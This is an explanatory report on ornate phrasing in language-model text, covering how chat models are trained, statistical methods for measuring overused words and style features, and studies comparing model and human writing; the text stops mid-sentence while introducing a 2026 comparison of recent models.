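# Ornate phrasing in language-model text: causes, measurement and detection

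## What is ornate phrasing, and how is a chat model trained?

Ornate phrasing is elaborate wording where plainer wording would carry the same meaning. People write this way too, and style guides have long advised against it, but large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, use elaborate words and figures of speech far more often than people do in comparable texts. Readers have come to notice this since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and a few of the words, such as "delve" and "intricate", have become notorious. Researchers can count such words fairly precisely, but they agree less on which part of making a model causes the ornate phrasing.

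Here is an invented passage in plain wording:

> The library closed in March because the roof leaked. Workers replaced the roof, and the library opened again in June. It now has more visitors than before.

An ornate version, also invented, might run:

> The library ceased operations in March owing to the compromised integrity of its roof. Workers meticulously undertook the replacement of the roof, and in June the library opened its doors once more. It now boasts a vibrant tapestry of visitors.

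"Ceased operations" means "closed", "owing to" means "because", and "undertook the replacement of" is four words for "replaced". "Compromised integrity" is vaguer than the plain version, which mentions a leak, because it could equally describe a crack or a sagging beam. The "tapestry" phrase also leaves out the fact that visitor numbers rose. "Meticulously" adds the claim that the workers took great care. The word belongs there if the writer knows that they did, but otherwise it adds a claim that may be false.

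A phrase is ornate if plainer wording could replace it without the reader losing anything. Applying this test takes judgement because few pairs of words match exactly. For example, "commence" is more formal than "begin", and a statute may need that formality but a recipe does not.

In *Politics and the English Language*, Orwell (1946) rewrote a plain verse of Ecclesiastes, which ends "time and chance happeneth to them all", in what he called "modern English of the worst sort". He replaced the race, the battle and the bread with "success or failure in competitive activities". By his count, the verse has 49 words and 60 syllables, and the parody has 38 words and 90 syllables.

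Studying ornate wording requires changing the words while keeping the content the same, which is hard. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer tried three ways in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006). He first took excerpts from graduate school applications and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest applicable entry in the Microsoft Word thesaurus. A mechanical swap can put a word slightly out of context, so he also used two published translations of the same paragraph of Descartes, and then a dissertation abstract in which he replaced the long words with shorter ones. Oppenheimer pointed out that word length is only a stand-in for complexity, which can also come from grammar or rare words.

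### What ornate phrasing is not

Orwell's parody has fewer words than the verse, so ornateness and length are separate properties. A chatbot can pad an answer to three pages in simple language, which is a different fault from ornateness.

Technical terms are often the plainest way to say something exactly. Yang and Lin (2026), in *When Students Write with AI*, treat the standard terms of power electronics as normal in a student's paper, and criticize language that becomes more sophisticated without becoming more precise. "Zero-voltage switching" names a definite event in a circuit, and no everyday phrase would be as exact. Their example of the fault is "requirement-to-check-to-decision loop", a phrase from an AI-assisted student paper, which they translate as an engineering design workflow. Its words are all common, but the reader has to work out how they fit together, and the phrase is no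 more precise than the translation.

What counts as plain also depends on the reader. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* gives the pair "glucose" and "blood sugar". "Blood sugar" is enough in a leaflet for patients, but "glucose" is the exact term in a laboratory report, where the glucose may be in urine or in a drip.

Orwell left the literary use of language out of his argument, and the same exception applies here. The style of a poem or a comic novel is part of what the reader came for, so plainer wording would not have the same effect. A user who asks a chatbot for a Gothic tale is also asking for ornate description, unlike one who asks for an email about a late parcel.

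"Slop" is a broader, looser term that covers low-quality machine text in general. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) lists needlessly complex vocabulary as one of eleven marks of slop, along with others such as invented facts and irrelevance. Slop can therefore be written in short, plain words, and an answer can be accurate and useful even if its phrasing is ornate.

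### Ornate words and overused words

An overused word is one that a model produces far more often than human writers do in comparable texts. Identifying one requires counting words in both sets of texts, whereas a reader can judge whether a single sentence is ornate by comparing it with a plain equivalent.

Ornateness and overuse often occur together, but either can occur alone. A model that opens every list with "firstly", or gives the heroine the same first name in story after story, overuses words that aren't ornate. A model that wrote "the diurnal luminary" for "the sun" once in ten million answers would be using an ornate phrase without overusing it. A long or uncommon word can also be the right one. "Embezzled" is more precise than "stole" because it means that the thief had charge of the money. Orwell allowed for this when he advised writers to "let the meaning choose the word", and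 he did not ask them to choose the Saxon word over the Latin one every time.

This matters for reading the research because most of the large studies count words. A count can put "delve" and "firstly" in the same list, and someone then has to sort them. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) offer a procedure for finding overused words and add that its results still need some checking by hand. Checking whether the words are ornate is a further step. Counts of single words also miss phrases made of ordinary words, like the student's "loop".

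### How a chat model is trained

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For any run of tokens the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During training, the model predicts each next token in existing text, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text.

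Most companies disclose little about that text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes it, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for one family of models. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web pages and scientific documents, and the developers repeat the text they rate as better. Next comes a shorter phase called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to help with mathematics, code and factual questions, and then a phase on long documents. The midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so even a base model may have been trained on some text like that used later for tuning.

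A base model continues a text rather than answering a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' outputs for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. The training that turns a base model into a tuned one is called post-training, and it usually has several stages.

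Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers to instructions. The penalty is the same as before, but Lambert describes computing it only on the answer's tokens, so that the model learns to predict answers and not prompts. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, a set of about 10,000 human-written examples was among the best available. Large synthetic sets, in which other models wrote the answers, now work best on most tasks. The Tülu 3 recipe used about a million examples, most of them from models such as GPT-4o.

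Preference training uses comparisons in place of examples. A grader sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The grader may be a person or another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score r. The usual formula ties the scores to the choices:

P(grader picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

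Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If answer A leads by one point, its chance is about 73%, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Once the reward model fits the graders' choices, the chat model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the score is only a rough substitute for what people want.

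Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DPO generates no new answers during training, which saves a lot of computation. In both methods, the training signal comes from judgments of whole answers, not individual words.

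Some tasks have answers that a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass its tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) traces to Tülu 3, rewards an answer only when it passes the check. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a common way of calculating the update, in which the model writes a group of answers to one question and each answer's reward is compared with the others in the group. If three answers out of eight are right, those three score above the group's average, and the update favours their tokens, including those that had nothing to do with getting the answer right.

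Ettinger and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. Training recipes have since become more varied. Lambert reports that in 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then merging them into one, which learns from the specialists' predictions. Kimi K3 came from nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten. It is harder to trace a habit of wording to one training stage in models like these.

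A trained model produces probabilities, and a program has to turn them into text. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally describes a model as a distribution over possible responses to a given prompt. The program picks one token, appends it to the text, runs the model again to get new probabilities, and picks the next. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on one overused figure of speech, notes that the model cannot retract a token once the program has added it.

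How often a word appears in a model's output depends partly on how the program picks each token. Suppose the next word after "The results" is "show" with probability 0.40 and "highlight" with probability 0.35. A program that samples from these probabilities will pick "highlight" about 35% of the time, while one that always takes the most likely token will never pick it. If tuning changes the probabilities to 0.36 and 0.39, the first program will pick "highlight" only slightly more often, but the second will pick it every time. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens.

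### Where ornate wording could enter

The training text may already be full of ornate phrasing. Press releases, marketing copy and academic papers all contain it, and a developer who repeats "better" text in training may be repeating the more formal text. If this is the cause, a base model should produce the overused words about as often as a tuned one.

Ornate phrasing may instead come from tuning. Example answers reflect their writers' wording, and if an older model wrote them, the new model can pick up its habits. The obvious test is to compare a base model with its tuned version, though this doesn't fully isolate the effect of tuning because the midtraining text also contains instructions.

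Graders may prefer answers with elaborate words because they like the words or take them as a sign of knowledge. Or they may choose answers for another reason, such as completeness, and those answers may happen to contain more elaborate words. In either case, training with a reward model or DPO would make the chat model use such words more often. Better instructions to graders about style would address the first cause but might do little about the second.

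Training for correct answers could change a model's wording in a different way. When a program checks only a sum, the prose around it doesn't affect the reward, so the reward doesn't keep the wording from changing. The wording could become more ornate, or clipped and odd.

Finally, the settings at generation time may exaggerate a mild tendency, as with "highlight". The prompt can also affect the wording. Developers usually place hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. Lambert's example of one tells the chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate. An instruction to sound professional could make the wording more ornate without any change to the model. These causes can also combine. A model might learn from the training text to use a word at a modest rate, use it more often as a result of grading, and then include it in nearly every answer because the program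 keeps choosing the most likely token.

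## How is ornate wording measured across many texts?

To test these causes, researchers have to compare the wording of thousands of texts, too many to judge sentence by sentence. They can count words, or measure grammar, word length or readability. Few studies calculate how often a writer picks the more elaborate of two synonyms, though this comes closer to checking whether a plainer wording would do.

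### Counting a single word

A word's rate per million is its count divided by the total number of words in the collection, times one million. The overuse ratio compares the rates in two collections:

overuse ratio = rate in model text / rate in baseline

A word's overuse ratio is its rate in chatbot text divided by its rate in the baseline, a comparison set of human text. Suppose "resplendent" occurs 100 times in two million words of chatbot text and once in two million words of human text. The rates are 50 and 0.5 per million, so the overuse ratio is 100. If the human writers had used the word twice, the ratio would be 50. If they had never used it, the ratio would be undefined, because the calculation would divide by zero.

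Zero counts occur in practice. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found one verb 35 times in student reports written after chatbots became available and never in earlier reports, so the researchers could not calculate a score for it.

Very large ratios usually involve words that are very rare in human text. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, found the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often in stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human text. Even if the model had written the name once every hundred words, the human rate would be only about 0.12 per million words. At such a low rate, a few more or fewer occurrences in the human text would greatly change the ratio.

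The analysis of Thai vocabulary in *ThaiTrees* (2026) covers only words that occur at least 10,000 times in both collections, because rare words would otherwise fill the top of the ranking. In a study of chatbot text, such a minimum could exclude some of the most conspicuous words, because people almost never write them.

### Significance tests and the log-odds ratio

With a chi-square test, researchers check whether chance could plausibly explain a difference in counts:

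χ² = sum of (O − E)² / E

O is the observed count, and E is the expected count if the word were equally common in both collections. "Resplendent" occurs 101 times in all, so E is 50.5 for each collection, and χ² is about 97. (The full test includes the counts of all other words, which add almost nothing here.) Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. χ² would be 94 with two human occurrences and 100 with none. The word's frequency therefore clearly differs between the collections, even though the overuse ratio is very uncertain.

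A statistically significant difference can be tiny. If a word's rate is 100 per million in one collection of a billion words and 101 in another, χ² is about 5, but no reader would notice the 1% difference. The log-likelihood score, G² = 2 × sum of O × ln(O/E), has the same limitation. *Modelling Creativity* (2016) points out that it shows only that a word's distribution is unexpected, and by how much.

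Both tests also treat every occurrence of a word as independent, although a writer who uses a word once is likely to use it again. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) therefore counts each document that contains a word once, however often the word appears in it.

The log-odds ratio with a prior, which Monroe and colleagues introduced in 2008, deals with the problem of rare words. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025), a study of American newspapers, gives the formula:

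δ = log[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + a₀ − y₁ − a)] − log[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + a₀ − y₂ − a)]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two collections, and n₁ and n₂ are the collections' sizes. The prior comes from a third, background collection of a₀ words, in which the word occurs a times. In effect, the formula adds the background text to both collections before comparing them.

Suppose the background has one million words and contains "resplendent" five times. Adding the background to each corpus gives 105 occurrences in one and 6 in the other, each in three million words. The odds ratio is 17.5, and its logarithm, δ, is 2.86. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016) gives the approximate variance as 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a), which is 0.176 here. Dividing δ by the square root of the variance gives a z-score of 6.8.

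| Human occurrences | Overuse ratio | Chi-square | Odds ratio with prior | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 100 | 21 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 97 | 17.5 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 94 | 15 | 6.9 |

The prior pulls every ratio toward 1, and a larger background pulls it further. If the background were one tenth as large and the word equally common in it, the odds ratio would be 67 instead of 17.5. Some researchers use no background text and add the same small constant to every word's count, as in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026). Because the ratio depends on the choice of prior, the method is better for ranking words than for stating how many times more often a model uses one.

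### Choosing the baseline

The same model text can give very different ratios against different baselines. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, published word rates for scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT-3.5 and for several collections of human text. Their figures give these overuse ratios:

| Word | Against biomedical abstracts | Against preprint abstracts, mostly in physics, mathematics and computing | Against news and transcripts |
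|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 572 | 57 | 232 |
| boasts | 34 | 12 | 0.4 |
| surpasses | 3.9 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

ChatGPT's biomedical abstracts use "boasts" far more often than human-written biomedical abstracts do, but less often than news articles do. The human-written abstracts are the fair baseline, because a baseline from another genre would mix the model's habits with the ordinary differences between genres.

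The baseline also needs many authors. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found larger grammatical differences between human journalists than between a journalist and a model. If the baseline came from a single columnist who avoided a word, the model could appear to overuse it.

Even within one genre, people and models may write about different things. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by having models continue human texts, so that both versions start from the same passage. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) object that the opening passage already shows the model which style to use. They gave their models only a description of the situation and topic, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

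To study the effects of tuning, researchers can use a base model's continuation as the baseline for a tuned model's text, but this comparison doesn't measure overuse already present in the base model. If both models use a word ten times as often as people do, the overuse ratio between them is 1.

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compares model text with human text of roughly the same genre and with paraphrases of the models' own sentences, which keep the content and change only the wording. The paraphrases were made by machine-translating the sentences into Japanese and back. Most of the recent models used most of the hard-to-read features under study more often than the paraphrases did. Compared with human text, the clearest excess was in two features, rare word sequences and verbs of human or animal action with lifeless subjects, as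 in "this asymmetry bites". Machine translation tends to produce common wording, so these paraphrases may be plainer than what a person would have written.

### The 21 words from PubMed

Juzek and Ward compiled their list of overused words in three steps, comparing word use over time and between human and model text. They downloaded 26.7 million abstracts, containing more than 5.2 billion words, from PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature.

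The two researchers first compared each word's rate in 2020, before chatbots were widespread, with its rate in the first months of 2024. About 7,300 words had risen significantly by a chi-square test. The researchers then separately reviewed the words with the largest percentage increases and removed those with an obvious cause, such as "omicron", the name of a coronavirus variant. When they disagreed, they kept the word. They stopped once they had 50 unexplained words.

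Even when a word's rise has no obvious cause, chatbots may not be responsible. "Mash", for instance, had become ten times as common, but ChatGPT is not known for overusing it. So in the second step they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize each of 10,000 abstracts from 2020 in a couple of sentences, then write a new abstract of about 200 words from each summary. It produced 9,953 abstracts, and another chi-square test identified the words that were significantly more common in these than in the originals.

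Finally, they kept only the 21 words that were on both lists. "Delves" had risen the most in percentage terms, from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million.

The list has 21 word forms but only 14 dictionary words, since it lists "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" separately. Some of the words, such as "aligns" and "emphasizing", are not especially ornate.

Ranking by percentage also favors words that were already rare. "Advancements" gained more than twice as many occurrences per million as "delves", but its percentage increase was much smaller. A common word could gain many occurrences per million and still rank far below the top 50. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) found that "significant" became 60% more common in papers on language technology after ChatGPT's release. That is 156 extra occurrences per million, more than any of the 21 words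 gained in PubMed, though PubMed covers a different field.

The procedure also misses words that ChatGPT overuses but scientists edit out, because it only includes words that have become more common in published abstracts. The results depend on the model too. When Juzek and Ward repeated the second step with GPT-4o mini, the rate of "delves" fell from 183 to 23 per million, while that of "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. They caution that GPT-4o mini still wrote its abstracts from GPT-3.5's summaries and that the method itself may account for some of the difference.

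Abstracts may not represent whole papers. According to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026), "harnessed", "unveiling" and "crucially" became more common in full articles between 2021 and 2025 but less common in abstracts. Abstracts were a better guide to full articles for many such words taken together.

### Grammar, word length and rarity

Ornate phrasing often involves grammar as well as vocabulary. In "undertook the replacement of the roof", the verb "replace" has become a noun, called a nominalization. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a list of 67 features, including nominalizations, adjectives before nouns, several kinds of clause and average word length. A program counts each feature in each text. Biber also grouped features that tend to occur together into six dimensions, one of which runs from involved language, as in conversation,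 to informational language, as in reports.

Researchers can compare features that occur at different rates by dividing each difference by the feature's usual variation. For each feature, the study of student reports subtracts the earlier average from the later one and divides the result by the standard deviation among the earlier reports. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) instead divides by the variation between consecutive passages of human text, because two human passages are never identical in style.

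Nieth and colleagues combined all 67 features into one distance, the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

The similarity of two texts is 1 if their features are identical and falls toward 0 as the features differ more. The researchers compared seven openly available models with human writing in five genres. Two random samples of human texts were seldom more than about 0.0025 apart, and every model was farther than that from the human texts in every genre. This distance doesn't show whether a model's text is more or less ornate, so the researchers also examined the separate features. All the models used longer words than people did in all five genres.

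Word length is easy to measure, but the result depends on what counts as long. *Large Language Models Penetration in Scholarly Writing and Peer Review* (2025) examines the words that GPT-4o preferred in scientific abstracts and classifies 40% as long and 73% as complex by their number of syllables. Miletić and Falk also used the average age at which people learn a word, which was the strongest predictor of whether GPT-3.5 had edited a passage.

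A word's rarity is usually a matter of how many documents contain it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, used a formula that simplifies to:

rarity = log[(N + 1) / (n + 0.5)]

A word's rarity can be scored as ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a word found in 500 of them scores 0.7, and a word found in 10 scores 4.6. Length and rarity both give "photosynthesis" a similar score to "resplendent", although only "resplendent" has a plain substitute.

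### Readability formulas

Two older formulas estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs. J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues developed the Flesch-Kincaid grade level for the US Navy in 1975:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The writing consultant Robert Gunning had published his fog index in 1952:

fog = 0.4 × [(words / sentences) + 100 × (complex words / words)]

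Complex words are those with three or more syllables, apart from names and a few other exceptions. The opening sentences of the two invented library passages show how the formulas work:

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Complex words | Flesch-Kincaid | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library closed in March because the roof leaked. | 9 | 12 | 1 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| The library ceased operations in March owing to the compromised integrity of its roof. | 14 | 25 | 4 | 10.9 | 17.0 |

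Both formulas rate the ornate sentence as much harder. But they would rate "The old roof wept, and the halls fell mute" as easier than the plain sentence because every word in it has one syllable. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is just below zero. Figures of speech in short words don't raise the score, but long sentences do, even if all the words are plain.

### Lexical diversity and whole vocabularies

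Lexical diversity measures how much a text repeats its words. The simplest version is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The roof leaked and the library closed" has seven words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.86. As a text gets longer, words such as "the" and "of" keep recurring and the ratio falls. Researchers therefore have to compare texts of equal length or correct for length. Paech and colleagues included a corrected version that averages the ratio over a moving window of 500 words.

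Studies disagree about whether language models' text has a more or less diverse vocabulary than human text. Huang and colleagues had Llama 3 rewrite human documents from eight collections, and the rewrites had higher type-token ratios. In several collections the rewrites were also shorter (in one, they averaged 90 words against 113 for the originals), which alone would raise the ratio. Length can't fully explain the increase, though, because the ratio also rose in a collection of forum answers where the rewrites were slightly longer. Miletić and Falk used a different index on scientific papers and found that passages edited by GPT-3.5 were less diverse.

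Lexical diversity is a poor measure of ornateness because ornate wording can raise or lower it. A writer raises it by calling a library "the institution" and then "the venerable edifice", but lowers it by using "tapestry" in every paragraph.

Other methods compare the frequencies of all words at once. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two sets of word frequencies, P and Q, with their average M:

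JSD = ½ × sum of P × log₂(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q/M)

The divergence between two texts' word frequencies is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the texts have no words in common. If an editor takes a 100-word text and replaces ten words that each occur once with ten that are new to the text, the divergence between the two versions is 0.1. Reversing the edit would give the same figure, so the divergence measures how much the vocabulary changed, not whether it became more ornate.

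*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) uses this kind of divergence to compare revisions of student essays. When people revised their own drafts, the divergence was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, while revisions by three language models averaged 0.476. The human revisions serve as a baseline, since any editing changes some words.

### Choosing between synonyms

A more direct measure starts from a pair of words with the same meaning, one elaborate and one plain:

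share = elaborate / (elaborate + plain)

If a text contains "utilize" 20 times and "use" 80 times, "utilize" makes up 20% of the combined count. A text about tools may contain both words more often than a text about weather, but that needn't change the percentage.

Published studies seldom report this share for a list of pairs, but it can be worked out from word counts. Miletić and Falk took 3,000 passages from papers published in 2022 and had GPT-3.5 improve them, with prompts of the kind that their colleagues use, such as a request to polish the text. Their word rates give these shares:

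| Elaborate and plain verb | Share in the originals | Share after editing |
|---|---|---|
| utilize, use | 5.5% | 39.4% |
| demonstrate, show | 18.4% | 59.1% |
| obtain, get | 75.6% | 91.8% |

The combined rate of "utilize" and "use" rose by only 4%, so GPT-3.5 seems mostly to have replaced one verb with the other. The share can be more informative than a word count, as "obtain" shows. Its rate fell from 518 to 206 per million, so its overuse ratio indicates underuse. But "get" almost disappeared, so "obtain" made up an even larger share of the two verbs than before.

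Huang and colleagues used a similar measure. They counted how many different synonyms a text uses for one concept, using WordNet, a database of word meanings. The model versions used more synonyms than the human ones. But the count treats "small" and "tiny" alike, so it doesn't show whether the extra synonyms were more elaborate.

Researchers have to choose the pairs, and even good pairs have exceptions. Miletić and Falk found that older papers more often used "utilize" in the narrower sense of using something to its fullest potential, where "use" would lose part of the meaning. "Demonstrate" can mean "prove", and "get" can mean "become". A careful study would check a sample of sentences by hand to see whether the plain word fits. Pairs also can't cover words like "meticulously" in the library passage, which a plain version would leave out.

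## How far does model text differ from human text?

Chat models released in 2024 used a few ornate words more than 100 times as often as human writers did, and their grammar also differed. Newer models have largely dropped the best-known of these words, but their style still differs from that of human writers. The size of the difference varies with the model and the genre.

### Models from 2024

In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Reinhart and colleagues took roughly the first 1,000 words of each of 12,000 English texts by human writers and split them in half. Six models each received the first half and wrote about 500 more words, which the researchers compared with the human author's second half. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, plus base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 in a small and a large size. The tuned models also received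 an instruction to keep the style, tone and diction of the opening. The researchers removed every text for which any model had returned something unusable, which left 8,290.

The table gives the human rate of five grammatical features and the rates of three models as multiples of it.

| Feature | Human rate per 1,000 words | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B, tuned | Llama 3 70B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
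| Nominalizations | 14.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Pairs of words or phrases joined by "and" | 6.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Adjectives before a noun | 43.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Passives that don't name who acted | 7.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

GPT-4o used four or five present participial clauses per 500 words, while the human authors used about one. This GPT-4o sentence contains two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." All four tuned models used these clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate, and nominalizations at about 1.5 to 2 times. GPT-4o used "because" only a fifth as often as the human authors. An "-ing" clause can leave unstated the connection between two events that "because" makes explicit.

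These features make prose dense, but not always ornate. For example, the researchers quote a sentence full of nominalizations from the larger tuned Llama, but two of them, "deforestation" and "pollution", have no plainer equivalent.

The overused words are more clearly ornate. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors, "tapestry" 155 times and "intricate" 119 times. The tuned Llama models overused "unease" most, at 63 and 101 times the human rate.

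A rare word is still fairly rare even at 155 times the human rate. If people use "tapestry" twice in a million words, GPT-4o would use it about 310 times, or once in every six or seven of these 500-word passages. Most readers of a single passage would not see it. They would be much more likely to notice the "-ing" clauses, although the ratio for those is only about 5.

The base models had high ratios too, but for different words. The small one used "Deborah" 52 times as often as the human writers and "Rambo" 22 times as often. These ratios probably come from a few stories in which the model kept repeating a character's name, so they are weak evidence about its style. On most grammatical features, the base models were close to the human rate. Reinhart and colleagues concluded that tuning had trained the models in a dense, noun-heavy style and made them worse at imitating other styles.

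The researchers also trained programs to tell human passages from model passages. A program that added up the evidence from separate features was right 96% of the time for GPT-4o, 91 to 92% for the tuned Llama models, and only about 77% for the base models. Programs that could also use combinations of features were right at least 93% of the time for every model, including the base ones. This slightly complicates the earlier result, because it shows that a base model can match human writing on each feature separately and still combine the features in unusual ways. The base models received only the opening text, without the instruction about style, so they differed from the tuned models in prompt as well as training.

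### Differences between genres and model families

The openings came from academic articles, news stories, fiction, podcasts, blogs, and film and television scripts. The tuned models used words like "tapestry" and "palpable", which might suit a novel, across many kinds of text. Reinhart and colleagues expected a specialist in academic writing or journalism to find the result overwritten or sentimental. The models had 500 words of the author's writing to follow, so they can't have lacked information about the genre.

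The measured gap also depends on the task. Reinhart and colleagues tested their programs on scientific abstracts that GPT-3.5 had written from only a title. The program trained on GPT-4o's continuations was right 71% of the time, down from 98% on the original task, and some of the others did little better than guessing. Features that identify one model's continuations may fail to identify another model's abstracts.

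Nieth and colleagues prompted seven open models with only a description of the situation and topic. The models' text differed from human text much more in spoken conversation than in how-to articles. In conversation, all the models overused constructions like "the manner in which", where most speakers would say "the way". Alibaba's Qwen models came closest to human text in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus came closest in academic introductions and how-to articles.

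Almost all the models overused nominalizations and present participial clauses in all five genres, as GPT-4o had. The exception was Qwen, which overused neither in stories. Adding one to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little, and no model reached the range of ordinary human variation.

Models from the same developer resemble one another even when they differ greatly in size. Nieth and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models formed a group far from all the others. Reinhart and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. GPT-4o and its smaller version joined clauses with "and" less than people do and used more words such as "barely" and "nearly", while the tuned Llama models did the reverse. A larger model was no closer to human style than a smaller one from the same family.

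These habits persist even when a model imitates another writer. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models write reviews in the style of particular people. On a map that places similar styles close together, each model's reviews formed their own cluster. The reviews by GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were farther from the human reviews than those by the other two models.

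### Human drafts edited by models

Many people use chatbots to revise their own drafts. Starting from a human draft might limit how much of the model's usual phrasing appears, particularly if the writer asks for few changes.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares human and model revisions of the same essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, and each student revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They tried several instructions, from a general revision to "minimal edits", meaning only the necessary corrections.

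| Change from the first draft | Adjectives | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Students' own revisions | typically under 5% | typically under 5% |
| Models, general revision | up 57 to 90% | down 40 to 60% |
| Models, minimal edits | up 40 to 87% | down 31 to 56% |

Asking for minimal edits therefore made surprisingly little difference. This may be partly because the experts sometimes asked in their comments for changes in content as well as corrections, which could conflict with a request to change little. But the students worked from the same comments, and the proportions of adjectives, pronouns and other parts of speech in their essays hardly changed.

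Some of the paper's examples are ornate, though an extra adjective doesn't necessarily make text so. One student began by writing that we are always looking for the "next thing" in technology. Gemini, asked to expand the essay, replaced this with "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement". The new phrase is grander and omits "we", which fits the fall in pronouns. In their general revisions, models also used 37 to 54% more positive words and 24 to 38% more negative words, so the essays became more emotional as well as less personal.

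The same researchers asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Essays by people who relied on it heavily had half as many pronouns as essays by people without it, and a third more adjectives. The heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with the result. People who used the model mainly to look things up or get advice wrote essays much like those by people without it.

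Model editing also makes different authors' writing more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that, across seven collections of text, rewriting by models kept the core content but reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21 to 50%. If a model moves all writing toward the same style, its edits could make an already elaborate text plainer, even though they make most students' essays more formal.

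*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) seems to conflict with these results. Its main editing experiments used three open models and a small set of simple features. Both findings could be true, because a model can change drafts a lot without giving them all the same stylistic features. Comparing a revision with its first draft also removes the differences between authors, which might otherwise hide the model's effect.

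### Models from 2026

The models in these comparisons are no longer the newest. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, has published the broadest comparison of recent models. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. An October 1 update (Graphite, *AI Tells*, 2026) added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and used the 9,974 topics for which all ten models had an article. Other researchers can download the articles and check Graphite's counts.

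Graphite gave every model one fixed prompt, with no request to imitate people or avoid familiar habits. It then measured the articles in several ways:

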